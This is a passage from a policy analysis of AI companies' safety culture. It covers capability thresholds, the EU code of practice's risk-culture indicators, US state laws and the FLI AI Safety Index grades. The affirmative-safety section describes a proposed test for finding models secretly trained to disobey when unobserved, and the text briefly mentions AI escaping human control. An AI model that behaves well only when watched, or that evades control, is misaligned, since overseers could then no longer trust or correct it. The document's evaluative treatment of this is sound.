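It is also unclear what meeting the threshold changes. The policy's plans include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats from both people and AI systems. Anthropic also wants its own testing to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. That sets a standard for how hard the company searches but no limit on how many weaknesses may remain, so it falls short of a key control indicator. The policy also recommends stricter measures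 for the whole industry, but Anthropic, which earlier that year had dropped its own pledge to pause, says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In its November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

This record is mixed evidence about Anthropic's safety culture. Anthropic gave METR data that no outsider could have demanded, and it announced the crossing before benchmark results required it to. But in August it gave the public a more reassuring account than its private report supported. The announcement would be stronger evidence that Anthropic puts safety first if making it had required the company to give something up.

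### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on biological weapons

Companies' thresholds are difficult to compare even when they cover the same harm. METR quotes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological weapons as of December 2025. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

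A model could cross one of OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's, or the reverse. For example, a model that gives novices a lot of help in making a known poison that could kill a few people would probably cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because the harm is too limited. Another model might save a modestly funded team of trained biologists months of work on a known pathogen that could kill many thousands. It could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing either of OpenAI's, because the pathogen is not new and the biologists are not novices and still do the work themselves.

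OpenAI's High threshold is easier to test than Google DeepMind's. Researchers can give some novices the model and others only older tools, then compare how well the two groups do a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for an attack. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the usual definition of risk, but an assessor would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many victims there would be. Neither company specifies in these passages how much help is "meaningful" or how much harm is "severe".

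A model that reaches OpenAI's High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches its Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. If OpenAI announced that a model had crossed its High threshold and Google DeepMind announced no crossing, an outsider could not conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous or that Google DeepMind was less careful.

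### Affirmative safety

With a capability threshold, a company can usually proceed until tests show that a model has become dangerous. Wasil and colleagues propose reversing the burden of proof, an approach they call affirmative safety. A regulator would set the highest acceptable risk for each type of harm, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below it. The developer would do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is low enough.

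Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Stating the limits as numbers makes it easier to see exactly where people disagree. For example, a critic could reasonably ask why the limit for concentration of power is 100 times higher than the limit for loss of control.

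The developer could draw evidence from a model's behavior, internal workings and training. One proposed test concerns models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. Testers would give the developer perhaps 100 models, some of them secretly trained to disobey instructions when unobserved. The developer would see only situations in which all the models behaved identically, and would have to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues thought that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

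A safety case might also have to include evidence about the company itself. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers could submit evidence of their safety culture or score high enough in an independent assessment. They base this on the IAEA's assessments of nuclear facilities, which include a review of past decisions.

This seems to make the criteria-first argument circular, because the regulator now needs a judgement of the culture to decide whether the system is safe. In practice, regulators can avoid the circularity, because assessors of nuclear plants judge culture without using the numerical limits. A bigger problem is that culture scores predict performance only modestly, even at nuclear plants. If a company needed a high score to release a product, its managers would also have a strong incentive to coach staff on what to tell the assessors.

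The obvious objection to affirmative safety is that nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities for AI. To show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. Testers also cannot safely let an AI escape human control to count how often it happens. METR had months of internal data on the speed-up at Anthropic, which had already happened, and still could not rule out a factor of either 1.3 or 3. A developer that must produce a figure below 1 in 100,000 might choose assumptions that give that result. Critics feared the same thing when nuclear plants calculated their own accident risks without minimum standards.

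A defender can reply that this uncertainty counts against the developer, because a company that cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 has not shown that the risk is small. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on earlier flights without destroying the shuttle, and Feynman saw this as a warning that engineers did not understand the seals, not as proof that they would hold. A company that releases a model has also decided, at least implicitly, that the risk is acceptable, and that decision is no better justified if the company declines to state a number.

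The reply is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't cover what a regulator should do when no developer can meet that burden. Strict enforcement would then ban advanced AI. A government might want such a ban, but it should choose it openly. A regulator could instead treat the numbers as goals, as the NRC did, and require developers to publish the scenario, the assumptions and the target for each safeguard. Assessors could then check whether the safeguards had stopped 96% or 99% of teams, even if they did not believe the final probability.

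## The European Union's signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and limit "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow it must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture", for which the code lists seven indicators.

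### Whom the chapter covers, and who enforces it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The risk-culture measure is in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

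The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The lead drafters had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

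So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August and also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. That last question comes close to asking about what Reason called a learning culture. Uuk (2026) also describes, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to use fines and removal from the market where necessary.

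### The seven indicators

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach". It is part of a commitment about who inside a company holds that responsibility. The first column below paraphrases all seven of the measure's indicators. The other columns suggest how an assessor might check each one and how a company might get around it.

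| Indicator | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who holds the evidence | How to meet the wording without the substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff | Messages to staff, and decisions in which leaders accepted a delay | The company; staff can confirm it | The chief executive emails everyone the framework and never mentions it again |
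| Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Minutes that show objections and what managers did about them | The company and the people in the room | Managers invite objections after they have announced the launch date |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Bonus rules, reporting lines and a record of who can overrule testers | The company and its board | Testers have their own director, but their bonuses depend on launches |
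| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the results for each team | The company or its survey firm | The company asks easy questions and reports only the average |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | A log of reports, with the outcome of each | The company; people who reported know their own case | Managers count trivial complaints as use and close each case with a standard reply |
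| The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | The policy and dated notices to staff | Anyone, if the policy is online; otherwise staff | An annual email links to a policy that protects very little |
| The company does not retaliate against people who publish or provide information about systemic risks to the authorities, if they reasonably believe it is true | The later pay, appraisals and careers of people who did so | The company, former staff and sometimes courts | Everyone is too frightened to speak out, so there is nobody to retaliate against |

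Companies do not have to show all seven indicators, because the Commission calls them "examples" and joins them with "and/or". According to the glossary, lists elsewhere in the chapter that begin with "including" are minimums. The two neighbouring measures, on responsibilities and resources, use a form of that word, but the culture measure does not. A company could therefore argue that it has a healthy culture by pointing to two of the indicators, or to others it has chosen itself.

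The measure on responsibilities is also much easier to check. A company is presumed to comply if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. An assessor could verify this from an organisation chart, though at Boeing some engineers still reported to their old supervisors after the chart had changed. The measure on culture has no similar conditions. Later guidance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), suggests priorities for all three measures but has a detailed checklist only for responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

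The indicator's wording on retaliation covers people who take information to the authorities, and perhaps those who publish it, but not an engineer who warns only a manager. National whistleblower laws may still protect that engineer. At Boeing, fear of retaliation kept some employees from making this kind of internal report.

Most of the evidence is inside the company. Companies must record their risk-management measures and key decisions and show the records to the AI Office on request. The glossary includes the commitment on responsibility in risk management, so the office could presumably ask for survey results or a log of reports. The public may get only summaries of the company's framework and model reports, without sensitive commercial information, and companies need not include survey results in either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight of 12 companies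 scored 10% or lower for risk culture. Such a score may mean that a company has a poor culture or just that it has published little about it.

### A staff survey, worked through

The anonymous survey looks the easiest of the seven indicators to quantify. In an invented example, an AI company invites all 3,000 of its employees to respond to three statements. Of the 1,200 who reply, 84% say they would be comfortable raising a concern about a systemic risk, 92% say they know a channel for doing so, and 76% say they understand the safety framework. The company then announces that it has met the indicator.

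The 84% represents 1,008 people. Depending on what the other 1,800 employees think, the true share could be from 34% to 94%. Neither extreme is likely, but fearful employees may have been less willing to reply, as with the FAA's staff survey.

The average also includes accountants and recruiters. Suppose 50 employees test models for dangerous abilities, 30 of them reply, and only 15 of those would be comfortable raising a concern. An assessor should worry most about this team, yet leaving it out would raise the company's average by less than one percentage point. The company could publish results for each team, but members of a small team might then doubt that their answers were anonymous.

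The choice of questions matters just as much. Asking people whether they understand the framework mostly measures their confidence. The company could instead ask them what it must do if a model reaches the next capability threshold, and count the correct answers. It could also ask whether they had a concern in the past year and whether they raised it. If 200 people had a concern and only 90 raised it, the figure of 84% would be much less reassuring.

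The chapter sets no pass mark. With a mark of 80%, the company passes on the first two statements and fails on the third. With 90%, it passes only on the second. The chapter also does not specify who runs the survey, who must be invited, how many must reply or how often the company must repeat it.

Hospitals have more detailed guidance on safety culture surveys. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care gives hospitals a standard questionnaire and recommends a detailed survey every two to three years, which leaves time to act on the results. It also advises hospitals to combine the survey with other indicators, such as complications and staff retention. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, for hospitals in New South Wales, recommends allowing six to ten weeks to complete, analyse and report a survey, and not running it at the same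 time as other staff surveys. AI companies would probably need to run surveys more often than hospitals, since they can release several models in two years.

A version that two assessors could check might require an outside firm to ask everyone who builds, tests or secures models the same questions every year, with at least 70% replying. Among respondents, at least 85% of those who had a concern would need to have raised it, and at least 80% would need to answer three out of four factual questions about the framework correctly. These thresholds are arbitrary, and managers might coach their staff, but the assessors would at least agree on whether the company had passed. If every company used the same questions about raising concerns, outsiders could also roughly compare the results. Answers about the framework would be harder to compare, because staff can understand a framework perfectly even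 if it is lax.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The code supplies half of what the criteria-first argument demands. It names four systemic risks that every company under the chapter must address:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

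Assessors therefore have a common list of harms, but each company sets its own tolerance for them. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers, explain how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words such as "moderate". It must also add a safety margin, in case tests underestimate the model or someone defeats the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter does not specify its size.

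A company may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the company judges the risks by criteria it wrote itself.

Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices with a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a biological weapon, and 15 of 50 novices succeed with each model. The first company has set its limit at 10 and the second at 20, and both have justified their limits in writing. The first must hold its model back until it has reduced the risk, while the second may release its model. If 90% of staff at each company understand their own framework, both companies get the same mark on that part of the survey, although one tolerates more risk. The mark is more useful for tracking one company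 over time, but only if its framework stays the same, and Anthropic, for one, has reworded its threshold for AI-accelerated research several times.

The AI Office can check what is behind these marks, because companies must give it their frameworks unredacted. Their model reports must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The office could challenge a company whose limit was much looser than its competitors'. That would be difficult at present, because companies differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Britain has a similar problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is the need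 to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

The security requirement is more specific. Companies must aim to protect their models against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This still doesn't set a tolerable probability of theft, but an assessor could hire such a team and see whether it got in.

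Assessors can apply several of the culture indicators without an agreed level of tolerable risk. For example, they don't need one to recognize a problem when a company demotes a critic for going to the authorities. But they do need one to judge whether incentives discourage "excessive" risk-taking. Whether managers acted "appropriately" on a report also depends on how serious the reported risk was, and assessors have mainly the company's own criteria for judging that.

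### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
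| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No protections in the act itself | Protection from retaliation, and confidential reporting channels |

The Illinois deadlines come from a summary by the state's Republican senators (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026), and the whistleblower provisions come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A count of these reports would be as ambiguous as a hospital's count of medication errors.

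None of the state laws has a list of culture indicators like the EU's. The closest item that the Illinois act requires a framework to cover is "internal governance", according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The states also let companies decide how much risk is tolerable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. This definition sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability.

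*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. How detailed the published frameworks should be is still an open question. Illinois goes further on verification and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Where compliance means following the developer's own framework, a developer that promised little will find it easier to pass. Illinois's fines are small by European standards, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A European fine of 3% of turnover would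 be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

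## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard released in July, compares nine AI companies, mostly by what they choose to publish. It covers 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and is the fourth edition since November 2024. Journalists, investors and job applicants also rely mostly on what companies publish because, unlike the EU's AI Office, they cannot ask a company for its unredacted safety framework.

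### Who grades the companies, and how

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Besides grading AI companies, it lobbies for AI policy in the United States and the European Union, and its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. When the new edition of the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

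The institute's staff first gather company documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also send each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The staff then sort the evidence into six domains:

- risk assessment, which covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can check the tests
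- current harms, which covers benchmark scores, privacy, safety incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, which the institute examines with indicators borrowed from the research organisation SaferAI
- existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, which covers legal structure and whistleblowing
- information sharing, which covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

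Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A+ to F in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages their grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Reviewers work from short descriptions of each grade. For governance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", while a B allows "minor gaps". For existential safety, an A requires "quantitative safeguards", but the description sets no limit on the remaining risk, so reviewers have to decide how much is acceptable. In the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), the reviewer Stuart Russell asked companies to prove that they could keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred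 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". The NRC's benchmark for reactor core damage is one in 10,000 per year, so Russell's figure is 10,000 times stricter, though losing control of superhuman AI could be far worse than damaging one core. Another reviewer might accept more risk than Russell without readers of the grades knowing.

### The grades

On the index's scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

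| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
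| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others because the institute appears to round scores down. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, while Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+ despite being almost a B-. In one passage of its full report, the institute gives OpenAI a C+, apparently by mistake.

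Existential safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers thought even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

### Why the grades changed

The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time. The panel and the list of companies have changed more. Seven experts graded six companies in 2024, six experts graded seven companies in summer 2025, and eight experts graded eight companies that winter. For the latest edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined it.

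A change of reviewer could explain some of the smaller changes in score. In the winter edition, at least three reviewers had to grade each domain. If one of three reviewers gives a C+ where a predecessor would have given a B, the domain score falls by 0.23 and the overall score by 0.04. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C when its overall score fell by 0.03.

DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, the most of any company, and Z.ai's fell by 0.24. Both companies' governance grades fell from D to F, but the evidence on their reporting culture is word for word the same in both editions, and neither company had a public whistleblowing policy in either edition. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat such companies. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The lower grades may reflect different reviewers or stricter grading more than anything the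 companies did.

Meta's and xAI's changes in rank are harder to interpret because answering the survey also affects the grades. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after changing its conduct by publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more evaluations. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. But Meta also answered the survey, which it had not done in winter, while xAI stopped answering. Participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta rose from D- to D+ and xAI fell from C to D. The answers also provide evidence for other domains, such as details of Meta's whistleblowing policy that are not public.

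The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and assessed newer models. Meta fell from D+ to D-, and a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, the kind of evidence that the new incidents indicator covers. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers criticised its military work. Nobody can recalculate these grades to exclude the new indicators, because reviewers grade the domain only as a whole.

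Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks also rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers praised the detail of its definitions, thresholds and arrangements for outside review. In the same edition, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta rose from D+ to C- despite a similar retreat. Readers cannot tell how reviewers weighed a more detailed document against a weaker promise. For someone interested in safety culture, the promise matters more, because keeping it could have required a much larger sacrifice from the company than adding detail does.

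Other changes are easier to accept at face value. Anthropic's governance grade rose from B- to B after it published its previously private whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk assessment grades both fell from B to C+, although the six indicators stayed the same. Reviewers complained that no company had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. The winter edition had already criticised Anthropic for this, so its grade may have fallen partly because reviewers expected more as models became more dangerous.

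### The indicator for reporting culture

The closest the index comes to measuring safety culture is an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". Its subject is whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that someone will address them. Unlike the two other whistleblowing indicators, which cover how public a company's policy is and how good it is, this one focuses on behaviour. The institute looks for six kinds of evidence:

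- documented whistleblowing cases
- how the company uses non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to reveal information or criticise the company
- whether leaders encourage or discourage dissent
- outside evidence of psychological safety
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to how the company governs safety

The institute also describes best practice, in which a company has at least one anonymised survey where 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and leaders who have praised internal critics. Reviewers should give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, to reward reform.

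This is more specific than the EU's code of practice, which has no pass mark for its staff survey. But the institute's evidence includes no such survey result for any of the nine companies. A 70% mark would also miss some problems. The invented company in which 84% of respondents felt comfortable raising concerns would pass, even though only half of the respondents who test its models for dangerous abilities felt that way.

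Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek show how differently the evidence can turn out.

**Anthropic** publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. The institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation there since summer 2025. It also credits Anthropic for endorsing California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. This record is favourable but limited, and support for a law is better evidence of a company's politics than of how its managers treat a worried engineer.

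**Meta** has the worst record of the three. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about working there or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving, which it says is binding. The American labour relations board had earlier ruled other Meta confidentiality clauses illegal. Meta's AI researchers can see how the company treats a prominent critic, although this dispute is not about the safety of an AI model.

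DeepSeek has no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over agreements or leaks. Its staff may be content, they may be too frightened to speak, or journalists may not have heard from them. The institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which makes the lack of reports even harder to interpret.

The best-practice notes treat few leaks as a good sign, on the grounds that the company must be resolving issues internally. That follows only if staff have issues to raise and a working channel for raising them. Otherwise, a company that intimidates its staff would do well on this point.

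Much of the evidence about larger companies has little to do with AI safety. Under Google DeepMind, the institute lists the case of a sales employee in Britain who complained about a manager's sexual remarks to clients. A judge dismissed all the employee's claims. It also lists the case of a former director in Google's cloud business who alleged retaliation for reporting a supervisor's drunkenness. Such cases may still affect whether an AI researcher dares to speak up. But Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so it will have more disputes of every kind, and the institute does not adjust for size.

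Track records seem to influence the grades. The institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10 on 29 points, and four companies scored similarly (Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7), but their governance grades range from B to D+. Reviewers wrote that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Legal structure probably contributed too, because Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which have to consider more than shareholders' returns, while Google and Meta are ordinary companies.

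The same policy scores show how little evidence exists on whether the companies' whistleblowing systems work. All nine companies scored zero for measuring this, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. They also scored zero for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation. The panel that reviewed Boeing asked for similar measurements and received none, but it could at least interview employees.

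The index publishes no separate score for reporting culture. Evidence about it feeds into the governance grade, along with three other indicators. If reviewers weighted the four equally, reporting culture would make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or about 4% of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on it would then raise a company's overall score by only 0.17 points. Culture also appears in a SaferAI indicator on risk governance, but that indicator covers published frameworks. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe and document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

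### Giving existential safety half the weight

The institute counts all six domains equally. Someone who fears human extinction from AI might want existential safety to count as much as the other five domains combined. Anthropic has a D+ there, worth 1.3. Its other grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.8. With half the weight on existential safety, its score is:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.05

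| Company | Published score | Equal weights, from letter grades | Half the weight on existential safety, from letter grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 |

The order stays the same, but all three scores fall. Scores calculated from letter grades are slightly lower than the published ones because rounding can take up to 0.4 of a point off each grade. Whatever the exact amounts lost, Anthropic would score at least 2.12, OpenAI between 1.89 and 2.05, and Google DeepMind at most 1.73.

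Few other choices of weights would change the order either. Anthropic's letter grade equals or beats OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's. The main exception to this order is risk assessment, where all three have a C+ but OpenAI has the highest underlying score. Giving that domain nearly all the weight would put OpenAI first.

The weights matter more in the lower ranks. If the current harms domain were left out, the letter grades would put xAI above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. This result is uncertain because some of the grades are Fs, and an F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7.

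So the ranking of the leaders is fairly secure if we accept the panel's grades, but how high each company scores depends on what one thinks AI companies owe the public. We also can't tell whether the grades are right by reweighting the domains. A panel less worried about extinction might have given all three companies a C for existential safety.

### Criticisms and the institute's replies

The most serious criticism is that the index measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that handles whistleblower reports well but keeps its policy private gets zero wherever the institute finds no information. Mistral, for example, states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it has published little about them, and its policy scores 0.5 out of 10. Scores can also be too high, because the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has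 to assume that official reports are truthful.

The institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It says that it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences, and that it fills gaps with the survey and investigative journalism. It could add that secrecy is itself a kind of conduct, and that giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward their silence. That argument supports a low grade for transparency better than a low grade for culture. Tegmark, however, told Axios that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, which "shows that they care". Five of eight had answered in winter, so the share has fallen slightly, and a company's public relations staff could fill in the survey even if nobody else there cared.

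Critics can also object that Chinese companies work under different rules. American companies often make voluntary promises, whereas Chinese companies respond more to binding laws, official standards and drafts that point to future laws. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain and acknowledges that these rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises. Companies that break the binding rules can be fined up to 5% of turnover, compared with up to 3% for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

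Reviewers decide how to use this context, and they grade companies from every country on the same scale. They gave Chinese companies little credit for obeying the law, and described deferring entirely to government guidance on existential safety as "complete passivity". That seems fair for existential risks, since none of China's binding national rules explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI. It is less obviously fair for current harms, where the law already requires companies to assess their models before release and label the models' output.

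A third complaint is that benchmarks understate harm, and the institute largely agrees. One of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Benchmarks miss harms such as suicides, psychosis and the concentration of power. Partly for this reason, the institute added the indicators on incidents and military use, and it advises readers to treat benchmark results "as a floor". The new evidence is also imperfect, because lawsuits over deaths often contain allegations that no court has tested, and a chatbot with a billion users will attract more lawsuits than one with a million.

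Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. Its customers can add the safety controls their work requires, and outsiders can examine the models. The index gives some credit for this, noting under support for external research that Mistral's open models give researchers deep access in practice. But another indicator rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once people have downloaded the model. Releasing models openly also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can do so and still write down which risks would make it stop.

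## Evidence from inside the companies

A scorecard such as the AI Safety Index can cover little beyond what companies publish. To learn more, outsiders can work inside a company, question its staff, or look at what its managers have given up for safety.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which the evaluators would check "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

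Anthropic announced the first such team, from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, its models' internal design. It encourages staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

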